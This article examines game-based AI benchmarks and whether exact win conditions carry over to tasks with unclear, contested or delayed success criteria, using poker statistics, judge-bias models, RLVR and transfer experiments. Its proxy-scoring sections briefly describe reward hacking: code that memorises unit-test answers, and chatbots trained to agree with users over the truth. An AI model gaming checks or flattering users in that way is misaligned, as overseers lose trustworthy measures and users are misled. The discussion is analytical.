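# Game-based AI benchmarks and real tasks whose success cannot be judged with certainty

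## What a win condition provides, and how success can be uncertain

Game-based AI benchmarks test AI systems by having them play games such as chess, Go or poker, whose rules determine the score. Researchers have used games to measure and train AI systems since the early days of the field. They disagree about how much they can infer from a good score about a system's ability to do other work, especially work that has no agreed score.

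When a chess-playing system delivers checkmate, it has won, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm this from the final position. Another system advises a headteacher on her school's reading policy, recommending more phonics for the youngest pupils and less silent reading. It is much harder to establish whether this advice is good. The headteacher never specified what would count as an improvement. Some of her staff care most about how accurately pupils decode words, while others care most about whether they still read for pleasure at fifteen, which nobody can check for another ten years because the pupils are five.

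### Games and payoffs

A game consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a payoff. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has already moved. The actions are the moves that the rules permit in that state. The transition rule determines which state follows each action or, in games with dice or cards, the probability of each possible next state. Play runs through states s₀, s₁, … to a final state s_T, where the payoff assigns each player i a number u_i(s_T). This number is 1, ½ or 0 in chess, and the number of chips won or lost in poker.

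A win condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines from the final state of a game who won or how many points each player scored. Because the rule uses only the final state, the result is available as soon as play stops and is the same for every observer. A computer can also play and score millions of games without a person checking the results. OpenAI relied heavily on this automatic scoring for OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the system played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks.

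Exact scoring is the broader term for any scoring by a rule or program that gives every observer the same verdict. The game can be complex, and the player doesn't have to know the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose goal the player has to work out, a program still keeps the score. Exact scoring also doesn't require a winner and a loser. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation game in which two language models divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each model has private point values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree before the turn limit. The result is exact because the designers wrote the values down beforehand, whereas a divorcing couple dividing the contents of a house has no such table of values.

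### Unclear, contested and delayed

A success criterion is the standard for judging whether a piece of work was done well. In a game, this is the win condition. Outside games, a criterion can fail to settle whether the work succeeded in several ways, which need different remedies.

A criterion is unclear when nobody has been able to state it fully in advance. For example, a couple might ask a friend for a wedding speech that is funny without embarrassing anyone. They will recognise a good speech when they hear it, but they could not write a rule beforehand that separates good speeches from bad ones.

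A criterion is contested when competent judges disagree about it. Suppose two sisters are dividing their late mother's furniture. One thinks a fair division gives each of them the same market value, and the other thinks whoever looked after their mother should choose first. Each could state her rule precisely, so more precision would not settle their disagreement.

When an outcome is delayed, people may agree on the criterion for success and be able to state it, but they find out whether the work met it only long afterward. For example, someone choosing walnut trees for an orchard wants the variety that will bear the most nuts. The nuts are easy to count, but the trees will take years to produce them.

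Waiting will settle the question about the walnuts but not the one about the furniture. The reading policy has all of these problems at once. The usual response is to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the success one cares about. For example, the school could reward whatever raises next year's reading scores. It would then have an exact score, but the headteacher would still have to decide whether that score was what she wanted.

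### Why luck is a different problem

A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards or predict the next card, and can play a hand perfectly and still lose. Luck and hidden information therefore make a single result a poor guide to skill. But the winner of each hand is clear once it ends, so playing more hands gives a better estimate of skill.

Playing more hands makes the average result a more precise estimate of a player's advantage. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of σ, the average over n independent hands has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of σ/√n. Suppose σ is 10 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets and the usual unit for winnings) and the better player's true advantage is 5 big blinds per 100 hands. After 100 hands, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1 big blind per hand, or 100 per 100 hands, which is twenty times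 the advantage. Reducing the standard error to 1 big blind per 100 hands takes a million hands.

Removing some of the luck from poker results makes it possible to compare players over fewer hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) do this in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* with AIVAT, a statistical correction that does not bias the average. It reaches the same statistical significance with a tenth of the hands, so by the formula above it cuts σ² to a tenth and σ to about a third. They report that their poker program beat Slumbot, the champion of a 2018 computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 4.1.

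Uncertainty can also come from a judge instead of cards, meaning a person or model that decides whether work succeeded and can be wrong. Suppose 60% of a system's reports meet the standard. The judge accepts 95% of those, but also accepts 30% of the bad ones, perhaps because they are long and sound confident. The acceptance rate then tends towards 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, which is 9 percentage points above the true rate.

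| Hands or reports | Random error in poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Random error in the judge's acceptance rate (points) | Judge's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 9 |

With a million reports, the estimate is extremely precise but still wrong. The problem can also be worse than in this example, which assumes that a true figure of 60% exists. When the parties disagree about the criterion, there may be a different true figure for each of them.

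Games have systematic errors too, but these tend to come from the rules, where the organisers can find them. In the board game Dark Hex, for example, each player's stones are hidden from the other. Plomecka and colleagues report from Kaggle's data that the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games between AI models. Their remedy is to have each pair of models swap seats and play again from the same random starting conditions.

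### From backgammon to Dota 2

Games appealed to AI researchers partly because they were already formalised. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points to the formal structure and clear rewards of board games. Both mattered to TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM around 1991. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. As the program played against itself, training adjusted a neural network to bring its forecast of the result at each position closer to its forecast at the next, and the final forecast closer to the actual result. Without that result, training could only have made the forecasts consistent with one another. The last version lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

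A game supplies data and a forward model, which predicts what an action will lead to. Tesauro thought the method might extend to robot control and financial trading, but he warned that it might struggle there for lack of both.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied much less on learning. It searched through enormous numbers of positions and rated them with an evaluation function that human experts had designed. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. In 2013 DeepMind showed a system that could play seven Atari games, and researchers could use a shared software framework, the Arcade Learning Environment, to test one agent on hundreds of them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human professionals. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games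 against itself, so all of its feedback about good and bad play came from the win condition.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, in April 2019. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games. Canaan and colleagues note that one human team beat it ten times in a row. The 99.4% win rate was exact, but it measured performance against the opponents who happened to play, most of whom had not found the system's weakness.

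In January 2022, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company wasn't using games as benchmarks "as much anymore" because it was shifting its focus to other domains, including natural language processing. IBM was also moving away from building AI around benchmarks. Richard Socher, former chief scientist of Salesforce, said in the same article that a computer that had mastered chess had not become smarter than people, only good at chess. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had said in 2018 that games were a convenient place to develop algorithms that would later work on real problems. Socher's and Hassabis's views are compatible, since an algorithm may carry over to a new domain even when the player trained with it does not.

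### Kaggle Game Arena

Language models renewed interest in games as benchmarks. In August 2025 Google and its subsidiary Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions, opened Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues for games by comparing them with other ways of testing models. Models may have seen the questions of a fixed test in their training data, and the test no longer distinguishes between them once they all score near 100%. Asking people to compare answers avoids both problems but introduces the subjectivity of human preferences. Games give a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and get harder as the opponents improve. Google acknowledged that a specialised chess engine would beat all the language models.

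The platform opened with a chess knockout between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*. The knockout was mainly a show, and the ranking was to come from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, for the reasons of luck and repetition given above. Mint also reports that AI companies have returned to games more informally, tracking how far their models get in the 1990s game Pokémon. David Hershey of Anthropic, who built the first public stream, valued the game as a quantitative measure of how a model is doing.

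In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them by talking. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) argued that real decisions are rarely made with the complete information that chess players have. Werewolf is played entirely through conversation, but its win condition is exact, so it can be scored by which side won, without grading the arguments. Kelly also claimed that the game tests the abilities AI agents need to collaborate with people in companies. Google had made a similar claim in its launch post, comparing planning under pressure in a game with the thinking that science and business require. Neither post includes measurements of work outside the games to support the comparison.

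The arena has since grown to ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, bargaining, a word game inspired by Codenames, and a cooperative game about collecting coins. Werewolf is not among them. Plomecka and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, report results up to November 2026 for 39 models from four companies over 147,015 matches. The organisers convert every match to a win, a draw or a loss, give each game equal weight, and fit a single strength to each model on the Elo scale used in chess. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Its 63-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against the runner-up. Second and third place are too close to separate because their margins of error overlap.

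Determining who won a match costs nothing, but the organisers spent about $1.44 million on model usage to play the matches. Poker accounted for 72.5% of this, because a poker match lasts 100 hands and costs around $35, while a bargaining match costs less than a dollar. To save money, the scheduling software stops arranging matches between two models once there is enough evidence of which is stronger. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used only 15.5%. Giving more matches to close pairs is sensible because the remaining error is mostly luck, which averages out over repeated play.

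Each match has an exact result, but the overall ranking also depends on which games the organisers include and how they weight them. The order changed fairly little when they tried six other ways of combining the results. A model's strength also varies a lot from game to game. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but has the lowest rating of all 39 models in one of the nine games it plays.

People also have to decide what a game measures. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate from 0 to 5 how much each game demands of six abilities, such as planning, social reasoning and language. The raters' agreement was 0.81 for chess, 0.62 for poker and only 0.34 for Dark Hex, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Only four of them knew Dark Hex well enough to rate it. The word game averaged 4.56 for language, and none of the other nine games averaged above 1.14.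 An exact payoff does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A suite with only one game that demands much language ability seems a weak basis for conclusions about advising a headteacher, however precise the ratings are.

### Exact scoring in mathematics and code

Developers apply the same kind of scoring to language models outside games. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they train a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model usually writes several attempts at each problem. A program then compares each final answer with a known one or, if the task is to write code, runs the code against a set of tests. In the simplest version, an attempt that passes earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce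 text like the attempts that passed.

In game terms, the state is the problem together with the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the payoff is the result of the check. The check is quick, gives the same result no matter who runs it, and takes few enough resources to repeat on a very large scale.

Checkmate is by definition a win at chess. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. The result is exact, since the code either produces the expected output or does not, but the programmer who wrote the test wanted good software, and passing the test is only a proxy for that.

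Suppose a function should count the days between two dates, and five unit tests check it. A program that only stores the five expected answers would pass every test but be useless for any other pair of dates. Another program might count correctly and pass, yet be so tangled that the next programmer cannot change it safely. Mathematics with numerical answers is closer to a game, but a faulty argument can still reach the right number, which is no use to someone who wanted the argument. Adding more tests makes it less likely that a bad program passes, but each test covers only a requirement that somebody thought of and wrote down. When the criterion for success is unclear, people cannot write down every requirement.

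## Theoretical arguments for and against the mismatch

Critics of game-based training and testing see a mismatch between exactly scored games and work whose criterion for success is unclear or contested, or whose outcome is delayed. They claim that skill gained by training on games does not carry over to such work, and that a game score does not predict how well an AI system will do it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, practising chess might not improve a model's advice to headteachers, but the models that play chess best might still give the best advice, only because they are the largest.

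Most of the theory behind the claim is older than language models, and its authors were writing about people.

### Learning from feedback

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a summary for teachers, feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and absent or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist who forecasts rain and finds out the next day whether she was right.

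His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he spread the disease because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein try to settle a disagreement about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, often very well. Kahneman and Klein agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that cues a person could in principle identify have a stable relationship to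 what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet these conditions, but poker does despite the luck, because good bets reliably improve a player's chances. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

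The argument for the mismatch can start from two premises: skill grows only with regular surroundings and prompt, clear feedback, and much real work lacks one or the other. Practising such work directly should therefore produce little skill. But the mismatch claim is about practising something else, so it needs a further premise, that skill gained at one task tends not to carry over to others. Kahneman and Klein offer some support for this premise in what they call fractionated expertise. Auditors can be expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will sell its products, but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Neither can feel where their skill ends, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

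The same article also describes a case that limits the argument. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nobody had given the nurses a win condition or even a list of what to look for, but they had seen many sick infants and had soon found out which ones were infected. Skill therefore does not require exact scoring, and some work with an unclear criterion may still supply enough feedback to learn from.

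Software can also pick up regularities that are too weak for people to detect. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the rest showed no difference. These results weaken any inference from human experts to machines, but only for tasks where the outcome is hard to predict yet can be measured, because the formulas had to be fitted to a reliable, measurable criterion. There is no such criterion for some tasks, such as deciding how two sisters should fairly divide furniture.

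In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer restated the distinction in a form that fits AI training more closely. They called an environment kind when the information in the setting where someone learns closely matches the information in the setting where they apply what they learned, and wicked when it doesn't. By this definition, chess is a kind environment for learning to play chess but a wicked one for learning to advise a headteacher. The definition also suggests fixing a mismatch by changing the learning environment. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, drew that lesson for software in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019): "We must build kind systems."

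### Worlds with a complete list of outcomes

A different argument starts from the methods people use to make decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl and risk all six, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose that each good egg in the omelette is worth 1, that washing the saucer costs 0.1, and that the egg is rotten with probability p. The expected values are:

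- into the bowl: 6(1 − p)
- into the saucer: 6 − p − 0.1
- thrown away: 5

The bowl is better than the saucer only if 5p is less than 0.1, so the chance of a rotten egg must be below 2%. The calculation is sound because the table of acts, states and consequences is complete. Savage called such a simplified situation a small world. He admitted he had no general rule for constructing a small world from the large one people live in, and thought this might always take judgment and experience.

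In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb named the ludic fallacy, from the Latin for game, which is the mistake of treating uncertainty in life as if it were the uncertainty of dice and cards. He visited a casino that had spent heavily on catching cheats and managing its gambling risks, but its worst losses had come from events that the odds of its games did not cover. A tiger mauled a star performer, and an employee failed for years to send the tax authorities a required form.

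The argument for a mismatch is that methods that compare the value of listed outcomes are reliable only if the list contains everything that matters, which nobody can guarantee outside the rules of a game. A system that has learned to act well only under that guarantee may therefore act badly without it. For example, an adviser could carefully weigh reading scores against reading for pleasure and never consider that the only teacher trained in phonics is leaving in October.

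In another of Taleb's examples, someone says a coin is fair, then tosses it 99 times and gets heads every time. A character who trusts the textbook puts the chance of tails on the next toss at one half, while a street-smart character thinks the coin is loaded. The textbook method also leads to the second conclusion if its user allowed for a loaded coin at the start. A fair coin produces 99 heads about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so even a prior chance of one in a million that the coin has two heads rises to near certainty. The first character calculated correctly but left out the possibility of a loaded coin. Considering more possibilities at the start helps, but nobody can assign a prior probability to something they haven't thought of.

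Savage also remarked that it is beyond human power to play even chess by comparing every complete plan. Chess players and chess programs have to act without doing so. For the same reason, TD-Gammon and its successors learned to estimate the value of positions they could not search to the end. This ability to act on rough estimates could be useful anywhere, but a player never has to consider whether the opponent might do something the rules don't mention. The mismatch argument therefore seems strongest against a system trained on games alone. A language model has usually read a great deal about the world outside games before it is trained on one, and it is an open question whether game training makes it less likely to use what it has read.

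### Problems that never reach a final state

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called a type of problem "wicked" decades before Hogarth applied the word to learning. They contrasted wicked problems with tame ones, such as finding a checkmate in five moves. The chess player knows what the task is and when it is done, while a planner deciding where to build a freeway knows neither.

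In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) listed ten properties of wicked problems, several of which mean that these problems lack something a game has by definition. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, and therefore no final state s_T, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently, so there is no agreed payoff u. Each attempt has lasting consequences, so a city cannot build a freeway, see how it works and start again. Rittel and Webber saw this as a feature of pluralistic societies, in which there is no "undisputable public good" and it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions without severe qualifications.

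If they are right, a developer who applies reinforcement learning to such a problem must invent the missing parts by deciding when the episode ends and whose verdict counts. The trained system will then be good at the invented problem, not necessarily the original one.

It is tempting to reply that "better or worse" is enough, because a developer can ask people to compare solutions in pairs and turn the answers into a score. This often works when one person is judging. With several judges it can fail even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three school governors rank phonics (P), silent reading (S) and a new library (L):

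| Governor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | P | S | L |
| Brian | S | L | P |
| Chloe | L | P | S |

Amina and Chloe prefer P to S, Amina and Brian prefer S to L, and Brian and Chloe prefer L to P. A payoff that matched all three majorities would need u(P) > u(S) > u(L) > u(P), which is impossible, so any score the developer trains on must contradict at least one majority.

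Still, Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, and most tasks people give AI systems are less wicked, in their sense, than building a freeway. A wedding speech has a deadline, its author can revise it if a friend dislikes a joke, and the couple are the final judges of it. Rittel and Webber's argument identifies a feature that makes some work unlike a game, and the mismatch should be larger for tasks that have more of that feature.

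### Choosing the highest score

The arguments so far do not say how much harm an inexact score does. A simple model does. Let V be the true value of a piece of work, measured from the average, so that an average piece has V = 0. A judge cannot see V and gives the score U = V + E, where E is the judge's error. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0. (E followed by square brackets will mean an expected value.)

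To find the true value to expect behind a score u, let

b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

and consider the remainder R = V − bU. Its covariance with the score is

cov(R, U) = var(V) − b(var(V) + var(E)) = 0.

R and U are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Knowing the score therefore leaves the expected value of R at 0, which gives

E[V | U = u] = bu = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

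If the two variances are equal, b is ½, and on average half of a high score is due to luck with the judge.

Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts of a wedding speech and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Let the drafts' true values and the judge's errors both have variance 1. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Its expected true value is half that, about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the judge scored without error.

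| Drafts | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value with an exact scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score overstates the winner's quality in every row, and the gap grows with the number of drafts. But the true value also keeps rising, at 71% of what an exact scorer would achieve (the correlation between U and V). To match the quality an exact scorer would get from 100 drafts, the couple would need to have this judge choose from about 3,000. With normally distributed errors, a poor proxy requires more drafts and overstates the result, but it is still worth using.

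If the errors have a heavy tail, however, the expected true value falls back towards 0 when the score is very large. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a score of u comes from a true value of v is proportional to the density of V at v times the density of E at u − v. When u is large and E has a heavy tail, the density of E hardly changes across the plausible values of v, so the score carries almost no information about V.

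For a rough figure, let V stay normal with variance 1 and let E follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls off as the fourth power of the error. For large u the expected true value is then about 4/u. A score of 20 indicates a true value of about 0.2, and a score of 40 only 0.1. Past a certain point, a higher score is evidence of a bigger mistake by the judge, and searching through more drafts makes the choice worse. (If the true values have the heavy tail and the errors are normal, the opposite happens, and an extreme score is mostly genuine.)

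Training can produce errors of this kind because it changes a system in whatever direction raises the score, including directions that raise only E. The trained system is therefore not a random sample of drafts. The program in the last section, for example, passed all its unit tests by storing the five expected answers. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that people and systems can exploit a measure once it becomes a target, as when chatbots learn to agree with users at the expense of the truth. He also notes that AI developers, unlike doctors or engineers in most fields, train directly on the numbers by which they judge progress. Training on the score breaks the assumption that V and E are independent, so the reassuring figures in the table no longer hold.

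For games, the size of E depends on what the score is used for. E is zero for someone who wants a chess champion, but large for someone who uses the chess score to choose an adviser for the headteacher, because it then consists of everything that matters in advising but not in chess. The exactness of the chess score does not reduce E.

### Progress where checking is easy

The most recent argument for the mismatch comes from people who are optimistic about AI. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the result. He expected AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions, which the table applies to a chess game, a function with unit tests, and the headteacher's reading policy.

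| Wei's condition | Chess game | Function with unit tests | Reading policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes | On output, usually; on readability, less so | No |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | Years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | One class of pupils at a time |
| The check closely tracks quality | Perfectly, if the aim is to win | As closely as the tests allow | Next year's scores track it loosely |
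| Results can be ranked | By averaging many games | By share of tests passed | Only by people, who may disagree |

Wei argues that neural networks learn by small adjustments, and that quick, accurate checks let a developer make many adjustments that each carry a lot of information. He contrasts this with a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He asks whether a system can practise a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. He says a model can get better at other tasks only if skill generalises from the ones it practised, for which people have their "fingers crossed", or by weaker means such as imitating human examples. Both writers expect a jagged pattern, with AI far ahead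 on checkable tasks and behind on others. Karpathy lists creative and strategic work among the tasks where AI lags, along with tasks that need context and common sense.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, the record of solved benchmarks cannot show that AI has improved more slowly on those tasks. It may have improved just as fast without anyone measuring it. A task could also lag because no company has yet tried hard at it. Karpathy posted an AI-generated summary of his 2026 talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which names developers' choice of what to train on as a second cause of the jagged pattern, alongside ease of checking.

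Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand, for example by writing an answer key or thorough test cases. Alperen Keles, a blogger whose work on verification Wei recommends, adds that which facts a machine checks depends on who chose them. Two people testing the same system would be unlikely to write the same tests. The choice of tests matters in one of Wei's own examples, that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that the site is leaking passwords.

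Karpathy's list of checkable quantities includes the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure this to the second and a developer can train a system to increase it, but viewers who stay up late watching may not consider the result a success. Combined with the model of V and E, the law predicts fast progress on U. How much of that progress is also progress on V depends on who chose the check and how well they chose it.

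### The case for exact practice

"Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, goes further than Demis Hassabis's view of games as a place to develop methods. Silver had led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The paper proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, an agent earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, build tools, and eventually persuade people to help. A simple and exact reward would therefore produce perception, planning and social skill without anyone specifying them.

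If that is right, an agent trained on a narrow score need not end up with narrow abilities. But the argument depends heavily on the agent's environment. The pebble collector learns to persuade because its world contains people who can help or hinder it. Chess doesn't reward tact, however many games an agent plays. The paper therefore supports using exact rewards in a rich environment, but gives much less support to using them in board games. It also assumes that a suitable reward already exists. If someone wanted the beach left undisturbed, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would not serve them, however well it did the task.

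Silver and Sutton took up both points in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They acknowledge a gap between simulations, which have a single, precisely defined reward, and reality, which has many rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose that agents learn over long periods from measurable consequences in the world. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, the agent would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination if the user later complained of exhaustion. They prefer this to training on a judge's opinion of a plan, because the judge has not seen the plan's results.

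This addresses the objection that rewards must be fixed in advance, and it helps when a criterion is unclear. It helps less with the other difficulties. The user can correct only the harm she notices, heart rate is still a proxy for health in thirty years, and feedback from one user doesn't settle a dispute among three governors.

Another defence is that games can help researchers study particular abilities even if they don't resemble real tasks. Researchers have long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and is easy to keep. When a system's business plan fails to impress, the cause may be its planning, its knowledge of the industry or the reader's taste. In a game, the result doesn't depend on a reader's taste and everyone knows the rules, so a researcher can study planning, or inference about an opponent, with few other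 factors affecting the result. If other work also needs these abilities, the game measures something that matters.

A low score on a game benchmark could be more useful than a high one. An eyesight test for drivers is similar, since a person who can't read a number plate shouldn't drive, but being able to read one is little evidence of how they behave at junctions. Even this limited use of game scores assumes that the game draws on a general ability to plan and that the system hasn't learned tricks that work only in that game. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies.

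People who train doctors, pianists and pilots evidently believe that exercises with right answers help prepare students for work without them. Medical students sit multiple-choice papers before they treat patients, pianists practise scales before they perform, and pilots land simulated aircraft before they carry passengers. Klein's fire commanders drew on virtual as well as real experience, and researchers turned the cues that neonatal nurses used into a course for new staff. Language models may show a similar effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that models trained on automatically checked mathematics and code developed habits that seemed general, such as breaking a problem into steps and going back over an approach.

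The comparison with piano practice supports less than it first appears to. Teachers assign scales because pianists already know that the pieces contain them. Pianists also spend years playing whole pieces to someone who can tell them, for example, that the slow movement drags, and nobody has tried to train a concert pianist on scales alone. The way human experts train suggests that exact exercises help when their content recurs in the work and another source of feedback covers the rest.

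### What each side predicts

Both sides expect that training a model on exactly scored puzzles will, at least sometimes, make it better at other exactly scored puzzles. Gains in mathematics or code after game training are therefore only weak evidence against the mismatch. The two sides make different predictions when the final task has an unclear or contested criterion for success, or a delayed outcome.

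| Evidence | If the mismatch is large | If exact practice prepares systems well |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model further on games | Expert grades of its other work stay flat or fall | Expert grades rise, most where the work needs planning or inference |
| Researchers compare models of similar general ability | Game scores hardly predict expert grades | Better players also get better grades |
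| A program and human experts score the same work | They disagree, and more so after training against the program | They mostly agree, or better checks close the gap |
| People wait for the real outcome | Early scores pick the wrong systems or plans | Early scores, corrected as results arrive, pick well |

The second row is limited to models of similar general ability because a larger model with better data tends to improve at everything at once. Game scores and advice quality would then correlate across very different models even if games and advice had nothing else in common. In the first row, a flat result from one game would not rule out gains from a game with people in it, which is the kind of game the pebble argument supports. A fall in expert grades would be more informative than a flat result, since it would mean that game training had damaged abilities the model already had.

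## Training experiments: what carries over from exact scoring

In 2025, several groups directly tested the prediction about further training by training models on games and measuring what else the models got better or worse at. They used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which are small compared with the models in Game Arena.

### Training on games

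*lmgame-Bench* (2025) is mainly a benchmark of six video games, but its developers also used simplified versions of two of them, Sokoban and Tetris, for training. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The simplified Tetris had a four-by-four board and only two kinds of piece. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each game, then gave both copies other tests.

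| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Restacking blocks, shown as a 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Restacking blocks, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Finding a product in a simulated web shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
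| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training more than tripled the score on the block puzzle when the model saw it as a layout, but did not improve the score on the same kind of puzzle described in ordinary language. Much of what carried over seems to be skill at reading grids. This doesn't explain the gain on the web shop task as well, because that task has no grid, though it does require a sequence of actions. Mathematics scores barely changed, but they had little room to rise. The database score fell by 7.5 points after Sokoban training, which suggests that game training can damage a skill the model already had.

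Learning to write out its thinking before answering, which would help at almost anything, may explain some of the model's gains, but not all of them. *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues, reports that asking for written thinking changed the scores a lot even before training. But on the 2D block puzzle, the game-trained models still beat the untrained model with either kind of prompt. Transfer also ran in the other direction, with training on the school mathematics problems improving Tetris scores. Training on a mixture of Sokoban and mathematics improved everything they tested, though by less than training on one of them alone.

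In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found larger gains from training a model by having it play against itself. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Because the model plays both sides, its opponent improves as fast as it does.

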